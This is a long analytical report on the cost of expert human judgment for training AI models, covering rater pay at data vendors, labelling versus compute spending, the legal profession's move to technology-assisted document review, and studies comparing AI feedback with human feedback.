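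One Mercor worker, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, joined several hundred people writing material for a client whose name they never learned. They made up questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed detailed criteria for what made it ideal. Each task took hours. Other contractors grade model output or write problems that the latest model can't solve. The pay figures cover all of this work, not just judging outputs.

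Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to criticise AI output. Mercor has caught some of them doing this. Without such a check, a developer could pay an expert's rate for a model's judgment.

### Advertised, average and reported pay

| Date | Who | Hourly pay | Kind of figure |
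|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | People comparing video clips | $7.25 | Assumption |
| 2025 | GDPval experts | At least $40 | Minimum stated by OpenAI |
| Early 2026 | Entry-level raters | $12–25 | Estimate from job listings |
| Early 2026 | All US "AI trainers" | $31 | Average from job listings |
| April 2026 | Physicians | $170 | Median of 23 self-reports |
| September 2026 | Mercor contractors | $105–125 | Averages stated by the company |
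| October 2026 | Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | Advertised maximum |
| November 2026 | Mercor contractors | $90 | "Average contracted rate" |

The highest pay figures are advertised maximums, which apply to the fewest people. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, lists hourly rates of $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists, and up to $120 for software engineers. Surge AI has offered management consultants and investment bankers $300 to $500 an hour, and venture capital partners up to $1,000, according to Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*.

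Mercor's general adverts offer physicians $110 to $250 and lawyers $60 to $150, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. An Italian lawyer quoted in the same article said his projects start at about $80. The $400 rate is well over twice the top of the advertised range for lawyers.

Mercor's own averages differ. In September 2026, Al Bayan gave $105 as the company's figure, while Dagens PS took $111 from Mercor's page for experts and about $125 from an interview with its chief executive, Brendan Foody. In late November, Mercor's home page listed an "average contracted rate" of $90. Pay may have fallen, or the company may have changed what it averages. For example, an average over contracts counts a two-hour job as heavily as a 200-hour one, so it can differ a lot from an average over hours worked.

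Few workers publish what they earn. In Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation*, a survey on a website for physicians, 23 doctors reported earning between $100 and $420 an hour for AI work with several companies. The median of $170 falls within the advertised range, but 23 volunteers may not be typical.

The $31 average comes from Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a recruitment article that combines listings from three job sites. It is consistent with the $29.33 average that one of those sites, ZipRecruiter, gave in June in *Ai Trainers Jobs (NOW HIRING)*. Mercor's article puts entry-level work, such as labelling images or ranking chatbot answers, at $12 to $25, and expert work at $75 to $200 or more. But Dagens PS cites workers on LinkedIn who reported earning close to €3 an hour for data labelling, an industry where one company had promised Swedish speakers at least €26.

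### Whether the same skill costs more

The averages show that a developer who replaces general raters with professionals pays several times as much per hour, even if nobody gets a raise. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. None of the averages goes back before 2026, so they can't show how much pay has risen since the early 2020s.

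There is little evidence on how pay has changed within a single occupation, and it is mixed. Mercor offered emergency physicians $100 to $200 in January 2026. By May, Remotive's *Emergency Medicine Expert* listing advertised a Mercor job at $130 to $300, though the projects may have differed. The median in the physicians' survey fell from $185, in a February copy of Mozibox, to $170 over roughly the same period, probably because different doctors had answered. Software engineers could get $70 to $110 in January and up to $120 in October. Mercor paid about $50 for general tasks in September, according to Al Bayan, and its *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* advert offered $50 to $60 in October.

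The amount of work grew much faster than any of these rates. In May, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) reported in *When you go from $2 million a month*, an article on Mercor's payments system, that the company was paying over $2 million a day in total to more than 30,000 weekly active contractors. The daily figure was over $3 million in a July job advert from Mercor and over $4 million on its home page in November. At $90 an hour, $4 million pays for about 44,000 hours a day. If there were still 30,000 contractors, each would be working about ten hours a week.

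Payments doubled in six months with no clear rise in the average rate. If qualified people were running out, that much extra demand would be expected to push pay up sharply. But expert pay can rise without raising the average if experts work a smaller share of the hours. Suppose half of all hours go to experts at $150 and half to generalists at $50, for an average of $100. If expert pay rises to $165 while the experts' share of hours falls to 35%, the average drops to about $90. Mercor doesn't publish the breakdown needed to rule this out.

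Developers can also get less useful work for the same hourly rate as models improve. According to Dagens PS, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, told Fast Company that he writes problems he believes no model will solve for two years, then sees ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. If he has to write several problems to get one the model can't solve, each useful problem costs several times as much at the same hourly pay.

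### Unpaid waiting and cancelled projects

In their accounts, workers describe having too little work more often than too much. Katya, who had been saving for an apartment deposit, saw her project stop two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced its cancellation. A few days after that, Mercor offered her another job, rating conversations between a chatbot and its users. The introductory meeting was 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

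Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a freelance communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers on the project also tripled. Her billed hours fell from 20 a week to three in total over her last two weeks, and the time she spent refreshing the screen for tasks was unpaid. Someone who bills three hours at $100 and waits another seven unpaid averages $30 an hour, about the average for all AI trainers.

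A team of 30 working for the Russian company Yandex learned by email that its project had ended after two years. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid time spent waiting for work. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports similar complaints from US data workers, including low wages, waiting for work and unpaid training.

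A shorter time allowance like Victoria's lowers the cost per judgment without changing the advertised rate, but the rater has to judge more hastily.

Some projects may end because the model no longer needs expert help. Al Bayan reports that a speech and language specialist who worked with Mercor said a model learned so quickly from her corrections that it relied on her less within a few weeks. Her account would support the idea that developers need only a limited number of judgments in each skill, but one person's impression is weak evidence, and clients may cancel projects for many other reasons.

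### What an expert hour costs the developer

Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates in *Mercor* that Mercor's annualized gross revenue reached $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Payments of $4 million a day to contractors come to $1.46 billion a year, so clients pay up to about twice what contractors receive. At that ratio, an hour that earns the contractor $90 costs the developer about $185. The true multiple is probably lower, because Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day and also sells other services to businesses.

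At $185 an hour, a 109-minute GDPval review would cost about $336, nearly four times the $86 that Patwardhan and colleagues calculated from median wages. One such review for each of the 33,000 tasks in the earlier estimate based on InstructGPT would cost about $11 million instead of $2.8 million.

At the November rate, Mercor's contractors could work the required 60,000 hours in less than a day and a half if they had the right occupations and could drop everything else. Still, a developer that can pay for it seems able to collect an expert dataset of InstructGPT's size fairly quickly, at least in occupations with many practitioners.

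### How Zhu and Kang reached 3.1 to 1

Zhu and Kang estimated the revenue of the main labelling companies in 2024, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and added it up. Scale AI's revenue alone was about $870 million. They then added up the computing cost of the final training runs for leading models released that year:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet
- GPT-4o
- DeepSeek-V3
- Mistral Large
- Llama 3.1 405B
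- Grok 2

The first total was about 3.1 times the second. They concluded from this ratio and the growth in labelling revenue that high-quality human data would become the bottleneck for AI progress if the trends continued.

The two totals cover different things. Labelling companies' revenue includes sales to every customer for every model, not just these six. But the labelling total omits raters whom developers hire directly and vendors that Zhu and Kang didn't count. The errors go in both directions, but counting only final runs probably matters most.

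Zhu and Kang report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, compared with 1.3-fold for compute. They acknowledge that Mercor drives most of this growth and that it won't continue at that rate. But the 88-fold figure is hard to reconcile with company revenues, because a total can't grow that much unless at least one of its parts does. Sacra puts Mercor's annualized revenue at $1 million at the end of 2023 and $34.6 million a year later, a 35-fold increase. Scale AI could have grown 88-fold only from a base of less than $10 million, which is implausible for an established company.

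Mercor was also too small in 2023 to have much effect on the total. If Scale AI's revenue doubled in 2024, the two companies' combined revenue also about doubled, even with Mercor's 35-fold growth. The figure of 88 is more likely an average of separate growth rates, in which a tiny company counts as much as a large one. Some of Mercor's early revenue may also have come from its original recruitment business.

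Zhu and Kang support their estimate with two smaller cases. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent about $500,000 on compute to train its MiniMax-M1 model with around 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, was trained with $360 of compute and 600 examples, which would cost $60,000 at the same price. Zhu and Kang note that even at a tenth of that price, the data would cost more than the compute in both cases.

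The $100 is a guess about what a person would charge, and Zhu and Kang note that MiniMax could have generated the data with another model. A developer also would not have to pay a person for every example that software can check.

### The rest of the research budget

Before a final training run, developers spend heavily on experiments, generating synthetic data and models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated these amounts for three companies. For the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from stock market filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from data about the models.

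| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are uncertain. For example, about 40% of MiniMax's training compute went to one video model, and Denain and Wu could only estimate that model's cost at between $5 million and $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

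Labelling revenue equals 310% of spending on compute for final runs by the developers that Zhu and Kang included. If final runs made up 9.6% of research compute for all of these developers, labelling revenue would equal about 30% of their research compute. At MiniMax's share of 22.6%, it would equal 70%. As a more direct check, Scale AI's $870 million in revenue from all its customers was 17% of what OpenAI alone spent on research compute in 2024.

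The ratio changes even more for MiniMax. The assumed $14 million for data is 28 times the cost of M1's training run but 10% of MiniMax's research compute for the year. The company certainly paid for other data as well. But switching from one run to the year's research compute changes the ratio by a factor of 282, far more than the factor-of-ten error Zhu and Kang allowed for in the price per example.

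Developers rarely publish what they spend on human data, so vendor revenue again has to stand in for their 2026 spending. Anthropic alone spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, or $11.9 billion at an annual rate, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Mercor's $3 billion in revenue from all its clients is about a quarter of that annual figure, though Scale AI, Surge AI and other vendors add to the total for human data. The Anthropic figure also includes running Claude for its own staff, not all of which is for research.

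Human data is therefore a large expense, but compute very likely costs the leading developers more. The two have recently grown at similar rates. Sacra's estimates imply that Mercor grew 22-fold in 2025 and about fourfold in the first ten months of 2026, while Anthropic's research and internal compute grew fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Mercor may have taken business from rivals, so the whole market may have grown more slowly.

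OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Investor.bg's *Какво се крие зад финансите на OpenAI и Anthropic преди предстоящите IPO-та*. For human data to cost 30% of that, OpenAI alone would have to spend $36 billion a year on it, 12 times Mercor's current revenue. The forecast may be too high, but it shows how fast data spending would have to grow to keep its share.

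### When spending shows a limit

The cost of the final run matters most to a company that copies a known recipe and can skip most of the experiments. Human data could be such a company's largest expense, but the company may be able to copy data too. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

A leading developer has to choose between more human data and more experiments, so its spending on human data should be compared with its spending on all research compute. That comparison helps show whether the price of judgments limits training, but even a high share wouldn't settle the question. One developer might spend 40% of its budget on experts because they are useful and easy to hire, while another might spend 5% because it can't find any more qualified people. Human judgment would limit the second developer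 much more. Signs of a shortage would be projects that wait for raters and rising pay within the same occupation.

Foody claims that developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, according to Dagens PS. If he is right, this is the best evidence that qualified experts' time is running short. But his company sells this work, and its claims about its supply vary widely. He told Fast Company that the network had over 100,000 people, while Mercor advertised more than five million experts in November. About 30,000 contractors were active in a typical week earlier in the year.

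Anthropic described a different shortage in its stock market filing. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as having "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" where customers wanted more than it could serve. Research uses the same machines, so the chip shortage probably holds back experiments too. But a company about to sell shares has reason to emphasise unmet demand, so this statement deserves the same caution as Foody's.

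Experts can be scarce in one field while tasks are scarce in another. Victoria's project had too many communications specialists, while Surge AI was offering venture capital partners $1,000 an hour. Expert time is most likely to run short in small, well-paid professions like venture capital, where developers have to compete with what experts already earn.

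## How lawyers replaced manual document review

The legal profession faced rising costs for expert judgment well before AI developers did. Each side in a US lawsuit can demand the other side's documents about the dispute, and lawyers used to read a whole collection to decide which ones to hand over. Once companies kept electronic records, this could cost millions of dollars in a single case. Since 2012, courts have accepted an alternative in which lawyers read a small part of the collection and software trained on their decisions sorts the rest.

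### Relevance, privilege and volume

Lawyers call this exchange of documents discovery. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) calls it e-discovery when the evidence is stored electronically.

A document is responsive, or relevant, if it falls under one of the other side's requests. Deciding this takes judgment because the requests are broad. One typical request asks for all documents that reflect discussions of unfair allocation of a product, or even fear of unfair allocation. Lawyers also interpret requests more broadly or narrowly depending on the opponent and the risk. They then have to hold back privileged documents, such as confidential advice from the company's own lawyers.

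If a party fails to produce relevant documents, the judge may tell the jury to assume that the missing ones would have hurt its case. If it hands over privileged documents by mistake, it may lose the right to keep them secret. A lawyer also has to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that the response is complete and correct, which is one reason firms wanted a lawyer to look at every page.

Manual review became impractical as the number of documents grew. In the 1980s, 40,000 documents seemed like a large collection. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) describes the records that the US Department of Justice requested when the telephone company Verizon bought its rival MCI. Verizon collected 2.3 million documents from 83 employees, and 1.6 million remained after it removed duplicates. Reviewing them took 225 lawyers about four months, working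 16 hours a day, seven days a week.

The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per document reviewed. That is a tenth of what one GDPval review cost at median wages, so the review was expensive because of the number of judgments. Verizon handed over 176,440 documents, which works out to $77 for each one.

### Limits on pay and reading speed

*Where the Money Goes* (2012), a report by the research organisation RAND, examined the cost of producing electronic documents in 57 cases at eight very large companies. Review typically accounted for 73% of the cost, processing the files for 19% and collecting them for 8%. The companies volunteered and picked the cases themselves, so these shares may not apply to other litigants.

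RAND also considered how to make review cheaper, but found little room to cut hourly pay. Companies were already hiring temporary lawyers, and RAND thought US rates for them might be as low as they would go. Lawyers in India and the Philippines charged much less, but sending documents abroad raised problems of security, supervision and privilege.

Lawyers couldn't evaluate each document much faster either. The highest claimed review speed was about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. A trained speed reader reads about 600 words in that time and understands half of them. Software that grouped similar emails made the work more orderly, but lawyers still had to read the emails. RAND concluded that to cut the cost by three-quarters, lawyers would have to judge far fewer documents.

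### How good manual review was

Lawyers resisted replacing manual review because they thought reading every document was the safest method. Recall and precision measure how well a review worked. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found, and precision is the share of the documents it selected that are relevant. A review that selects 80 of 100 relevant documents, along with 20 irrelevant ones, has 80% recall and 80% precision.

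*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) showed early on that keyword search can miss most of the relevant documents in a lawsuit. The study used IBM's search software on about 40,000 documents from a large corporate case. Two paralegals ran searches for the two defense lawyers, who kept asking for more until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents, but the searches had found only 20% on average.

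The lawyers didn't notice how much was missing because they saw only the documents their searches returned, and 79% of those were relevant. Other documents were hard to find because people used different words for the same thing. People involved in an accident had called it an "event", a "difficulty" or an "unfortunate situation". One device appeared under five different names, which took the researchers 40 hours of searching to find.

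Requiring more search words lowers recall. Blair and Maron give an example of a search that requires two words. If the searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of the first word and a 50% chance of thinking of the second, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing the first and a 60% chance of containing the second, the search has a 12.6% chance of finding that document (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6).

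This study tested search, so it provides little evidence about people who read every document. When Blair and Maron gave the two lawyers the same documents twice without telling them, their decisions were almost perfectly consistent. But these lawyers had worked on the case from the beginning, unlike most of the people who do large reviews.

Roitblat and colleagues tested that kind of review by having two teams of five experienced reviewers judge 5,000 of the Verizon documents again. The teams agreed with each other on 70% of the documents and with the original lawyers on 76% and 72%.

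Even these figures overstate the agreement, because most documents were irrelevant. The original lawyers had marked only 9.8% of the sample as responsive, so someone who rejected every document without reading it would have agreed with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 between the two teams. Of the 2,067 documents that at least one team marked as responsive, both teams marked 28%. Oot, a senior Verizon lawyer and co-author of the study, then settled the teams' disagreements. In the final labels, 56% of the documents that the original lawyers had considered responsive were still marked as non-responsive.

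Barnett and Godjevac found something similar when seven teams with the same training reviewed about 12,000 groups of documents. According to RAND, the strictest team marked 23% of the groups as responsive and the most generous 54%. All seven agreed that a group was responsive in only 9% of cases.

Researchers differ on why reviewers disagree about relevance. e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) describes two camps, one that blames careless reviewers and one that considers relevance itself fuzzy. Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012), in *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*, found that giving an assessor detailed guidelines instead of a general description did not significantly increase agreement. Better instructions should have helped if the problem were unclear wording.

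### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review, which lawyers also call predictive coding, usually follows a loop:

1. Lawyers label a first set of documents as relevant or not. They may find these by keyword search or draw them at random.
2. A classifier learns from the labels and gives every other document a score, which estimates the probability that it is relevant.
3. Lawyers read the unread documents with the highest scores and label them.
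4. The classifier learns from the new labels and updates all the scores. The loop repeats until the top of the list contains few relevant documents.
5. Lawyers check a random sample of the documents that nobody has read.

The classifier can be simple. One common type gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a document. A word's weight is positive if it occurs mostly in relevant documents. No single word has to be present, so a document about an "unfortunate situation" can still score highly if it mentions the right people and machines. The loop also picks up words the lawyers hadn't thought of. If a new name for a device appears in a few relevant documents, the classifier gives that name a positive weight.

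A team at the University of Waterloo adapted a spam filter for document review. For four requests, its reviewers first searched for and judged about 12,500 documents, at 22 seconds each. They then reviewed about 50,000 documents in order of the filter's scores, at three seconds each, with one keystroke per decision. The work took 118 hours. A person read every document the team produced, so the filter only determined which documents went unread.

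### Estimating what the review missed

Recall is hard to measure because nobody knows how many of the unread documents are relevant. Lawyers can estimate it from the random sample in the last step. Suppose a company has a million documents. Its lawyers read 40,000 and find 30,000 relevant ones, then draw 2,400 at random from the 960,000 they haven't read. Twelve of these are relevant.

Twelve out of 2,400 is 0.5%, which implies about 4,800 relevant documents in the unread part. Estimated recall is therefore

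30,000 / (30,000 + 4,800) = 86%

The sample could easily have contained a few more or fewer relevant documents by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the number of relevant documents missed runs from about 2,500 to 8,400, so recall is probably between 78% and 92%. At the Verizon price, the sample costs about $20,000, while reading all the unread documents would cost $8.2 million.

The sample has to be larger when relevant documents are rarer. If the lawyers had found only 3,000 relevant documents, the same 86% recall would have left about 480 among the 960,000. A sample of 2,400 would contain about one of them on average, and the lawyers would need to read 24,000 documents to find about 12. Saunders and colleagues had the same problem when they watched a careful agent for rare catastrophes.

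Errors by the person who checks the sample also distort the recall estimate. If that reviewer wrongly marked 1% of the irrelevant documents as relevant, the sample would seem to contain about 36 relevant documents instead of 12, and estimated recall would drop to 68%. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) deals with unreliable labels of this kind. Grossman's summary in *Selected publications* is that when the software and an earlier reviewer disagree, the software may have found a relevant document that the reviewer missed.

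### Comparing people with the software

The best-known comparison uses data from TREC, an annual competition for search technology run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2009, teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, to answer mock legal requests. Law students and professional reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. The teams could appeal these judgments to a senior lawyer, whose decision was final.

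Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, realised that they could also score the reviewers' first judgments against the final ones. They compared these first judgments with the results of two teams, Waterloo and the company H5. H5 refined many precise search queries instead of training a classifier, but it also relied on repeated rounds of human checking.

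| Subject of request | Manual recall | Manual precision | Assisted recall | Assisted precision | Share of documents read in assisted review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 75.6% | 5.0% | 77.8% | 91.2% | 0.7% |
| An accounting standard | 79.9% | 26.7% | 67.3% | 88.4% | 1.5% |
| Financial forecasts | 25.2% | 12.5% | 86.5% | 69.2% | 0.5% |
| Destroying documents | 36.9% | 25.5% | 76.2% | 84.4% | 2.4% |
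| Football and gambling | 79.0% | 89.0% | 76.1% | 90.7% | 4.1% |
| Average | 59.3% | 31.7% | 76.7% | 84.7% | 1.9% |

The difference in average precision is highly statistically significant, but the difference in average recall is not. The software-assisted teams had much better recall on two requests and about the same or somewhat worse recall on the others. Grossman and Cormack's results are therefore good evidence that people can read only 1.9% of the documents without losing recall, but weaker evidence that they will find more relevant documents.

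Manual precision was very low for prepay transactions because relevant documents were so rare. The figures imply that about 2,500 of the 836,165 documents were relevant and that the students would have wrongly selected about 4% of the rest. Those errors would have made up 19 out of every 20 documents they selected. A second check of the selected documents would remove many of these errors at moderate cost, so the comparison understates how precise manual review with such a check would be.

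In their 2011 study, Grossman and Cormack also looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed. They judged 65% of these misses to be plain errors, such as rejecting an email whose author planned to be "shredding" until 11am. They attributed another 31% to misreading the guidelines and considered only 4% debatable. They made these judgments themselves, so people who consider relevance fuzzy have reason to doubt the 4%. Grossman and Cormack returned to whether inconsistent reviews come from human error or differences of opinion in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*.

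There are several other objections to the comparison:

- Grossman and Cormack chose two of the 11 competing teams and knew that these had the best results. They corrected their statistics for this, but the results still show what the best teams could do and not what a typical law firm would achieve.
- Cormack had built Waterloo's system, and both authors helped to organise the legal part of TREC.
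- The teams could consult the senior lawyer who later decided the appeals. The reviewers had more detailed written guidelines but were not the ones bringing appeals.

The official report on the 2011 competition partly addresses the doubt about the choice of teams. According to a software vendor's blog, eDiscovery Daily Blog, the report concluded that several participants between 2008 and 2011 reached about the highest recall the test could reliably measure, while people read only a fraction of the documents.

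Legal training made less difference than lawyers might expect. The law students averaged 78% recall on their two requests, while the professional reviewers averaged 47% on their three. The requests differed, so this doesn't prove that the students were better. The same blog reports a study by the information scientist William Webber in which two high-school students did better than trained reviewers, though two is a very small sample. If review mostly requires careful attention, a classifier has an advantage over people because it doesn't get tired.

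### Acceptance by the courts

At the end of 2011, RAND could find no published case in which a named litigant had used predictive coding. No court had clearly approved the method, and few lawyers wanted to be the first to defend it. RAND also noted that law firms stood to lose income, since about 70% of the money spent on producing documents went to outside lawyers.

The first court approval came in February 2012 in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a discrimination suit against an advertising company. In the opinion, quoted in Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations*, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck of the federal court in Manhattan wrote that the aim was higher recall and precision than another method would achieve, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. He cited Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article for this. He had commented on a draft of that article, so the ruling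 was not entirely independent of the research.

In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), a dispute between two mining companies, Judge Peck called it settled law that courts will let a party use technology-assisted review on its own documents. He added that the method should not have to meet a higher standard than keyword search or manual review.

In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the plaintiff wanted the city to use technology-assisted review, but the city preferred keyword search. Peck thought the plaintiff's method was better but refused to impose it, because the party that holds the documents is usually in the best position to choose how to search them. Peck's three opinions allowed parties to use the cheaper method but didn't require it. Other courts don't have to follow them.

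### How much money it saves

In Grossman and Cormack's comparison, people read only 1.9% of the documents, a fifty-fold saving, but the size of the saving depends on how many documents are relevant. The teams produced at most 2.8% of the Enron collection for any request, while Verizon produced 11% of its collection. Having a lawyer read only those 176,440 documents, at $8.50 each, would have cost $1.5 million, plus the cost of training the classifier. That would still have saved close to 90% of the cost of reading the whole collection.

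RAND cites an estimate by the software vendor Equivio that predictive coding would have saved about 80% of lawyers' hours in one review. The estimate excludes the vendor's fee. RAND set a goal of cutting review costs by 75%, which would lower the total cost of producing documents by 55%, since collection and processing costs would stay the same.

Lower costs per case don't guarantee lower total spending. If all the remaining costs grew in proportion to the number of documents, a collection 2.2 times as large would cancel the 55% saving. RAND's interviewees also reported large costs for preserving records in case of a lawsuit, and some believed they spent more on this than on producing documents. Most had never tracked the amount, so any comparison of total discovery spending then and now lacks a reliable starting figure for preservation.

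### Replacing the classifier with a language model

A large language model can label documents without a training set. Lawyers describe in writing what they are looking for, and the model reads each document, labels it and can give a reason. This saves lawyers the time of training a classifier, but they have to pay for the model to read the whole collection.

In the Enron comparison, the teams read an average of 15,521 documents per request and produced 7,973 of them. If lawyers still want to read everything they produce, a language model could save them from reading at most the other 7,548, which would cost about $64,000 to review at Verizon's price. That is just under 8 cents for each document in the whole collection, so the model would have to cost less than that, including the vendor's fee, to be cheaper than the older method. The saving would be larger if lawyers trusted the model enough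 to produce documents unread, but they would then risk handing over privileged ones.

Written instructions may also be a weak point. Webber and colleagues found that detailed guidelines didn't noticeably improve agreement between people. A model may apply the instructions more consistently than a team of tired reviewers, but it can't apply a distinction that the lawyer didn't write down. In the older method, lawyers show the classifier what they mean through thousands of decisions, including some about situations they hadn't foreseen.

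Researchers who test search engines have been arguing about using language models to judge relevance since at least 2024. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* (2024) compares fully manual assessment with three ways of using a model. The model can make all the decisions, people can correct its labels, or it can filter the documents that people will judge. Each choice trades cost against quality. Filtering would be the smallest change in discovery, since the older classifiers already do it.

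*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) argues against using large language models to create the standard for evaluating search systems. The paper describes a 2001 experiment in which researchers replaced human judgments with random ones, which made the best search systems look like the worst. Language models judge far better than chance, but they can cause a similar problem when they fail to recognise relevant documents, because a system that finds those documents loses points.

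Human judgments are also limited as a test of strong systems. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), people relabeled documents from a 2019 search test. Most systems kept their places in the ranking, but some did much worse with the new labels, and some were already as good as people at ranking documents. A test based on one person's labels can't show whether such a system has improved further. A law firm that uses ordinary reviewers to check a strong model would have the same problem, so it would need to send disagreements to a senior lawyer who knows the case.

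### Where the comparison with AI training fails

Document review shows that experts can go from judging everything to training software and auditing its results. In the TREC comparison, the experts' work shrank about 50-fold with no measurable loss of recall. Document review also shows that people may accept such a change even when mistakes have legal consequences, as long as they can use a random sample to estimate what the software missed.

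But a factor of 50 is much less than the factor of 600 by which costs rose in the earlier invented example of long expert work. The classifier also needed thousands of judgments, which were affordable because each took only seconds or minutes. Even the smallest effort in the TREC comparison involved reading 4,369 documents. At $200 per judgment, that many would cost about $874,000, and the lawyers would have to start again for the next request.

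What counts as relevant also stays fairly stable during a case. A document relevant in the first week is normally still relevant in the tenth, so old labels remain useful. However, in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack found that people judged a document relevant at a rate of 0.42 when they saw it among documents chosen for their high scores, compared with 0.54 when the other documents were chosen at random or because the classifier was unsure about them. The loop can therefore affect the labels it learns from, even though it doesn't change the documents.

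Enron's employees wrote their emails years before anyone trained a classifier on them, so they weren't trying to get a high relevance score. Lawyers who audit a random sample of unread documents are therefore learning about a fixed collection. But a language model in training adapts to the reward model that scores it, so an audit of its outputs goes out of date as training continues.

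## AI models as raters

AI developers can give a large language model written instructions and have it make judgments instead of paying a person. Researchers call these judgments AI feedback when developers train a model on them. AI judges usually cost so little that their accuracy matters more than their price. A judge accurate enough to train a chatbot may still be unable to tell two strong models apart.

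### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. The researchers wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. One tells the judge to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Training had two stages, the first with written criticism and the second with comparisons:

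1. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and a language model wrote another 140,335.
2. A chatbot trained only to be helpful answered each prompt. It then criticised its own answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, four times in all.
3. Anthropic trained a new model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate language model judged which one fitted a randomly chosen principle better.
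5. A reward model learned from these comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trained the chatbot to score well, as in RLHF.

In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends an app for it. The chatbot then criticises its own answer because this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and rewrites the answer to advise against it. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

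The AI judge in the fourth step can give a probability instead of picking a winner. If it gives the first answer a 70% probability of being better, the reward model learns to predict 70%. This worked much better than recording every comparison as a clear win, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly accurate.

Anthropic still used a lot of human judgment. The AI judge made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, but people made 135,296 for helpfulness, or 43% of the total. Anthropic had also used human feedback to train the helpful chatbot that produced the first answers. People wrote the principles and many of the prompts, and crowdworkers made more than 18,000 further comparisons to test the results.

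In those tests, crowdworkers found the new models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels. But this wasn't a fair comparison of human and AI labels. The crowdworkers who supplied the older labels had rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", while Anthropic told those in the new tests to prefer answers that explained the objection. The models trained on AI feedback had also been through the extra stage of criticism and rewriting.

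### A direct comparison with human feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) seems to be the first direct comparison of human and AI labels for training. The Google researchers took sets of paired outputs that people had already judged, including OpenAI's Reddit summaries, and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, judge the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of a much smaller model. Three people ranked the outputs in each of about 2,000 test cases.

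| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback on both tasks. On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, it did better. People rated 88% of the replies harmless after training on AI feedback, compared with 76% after human feedback and 64% for the starting model. Both kinds of training made the summaries longer, and people tend to prefer longer ones. When Lee and colleagues correct for length, over half of the improvement in summaries disappears. The correction affects both kinds of training about equally, so the two remain comparable.

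The AI judge doesn't have to be much larger than the model it trains. When a judge of the same size labelled the summaries, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. Adding AI labels to human ones brought no improvement.

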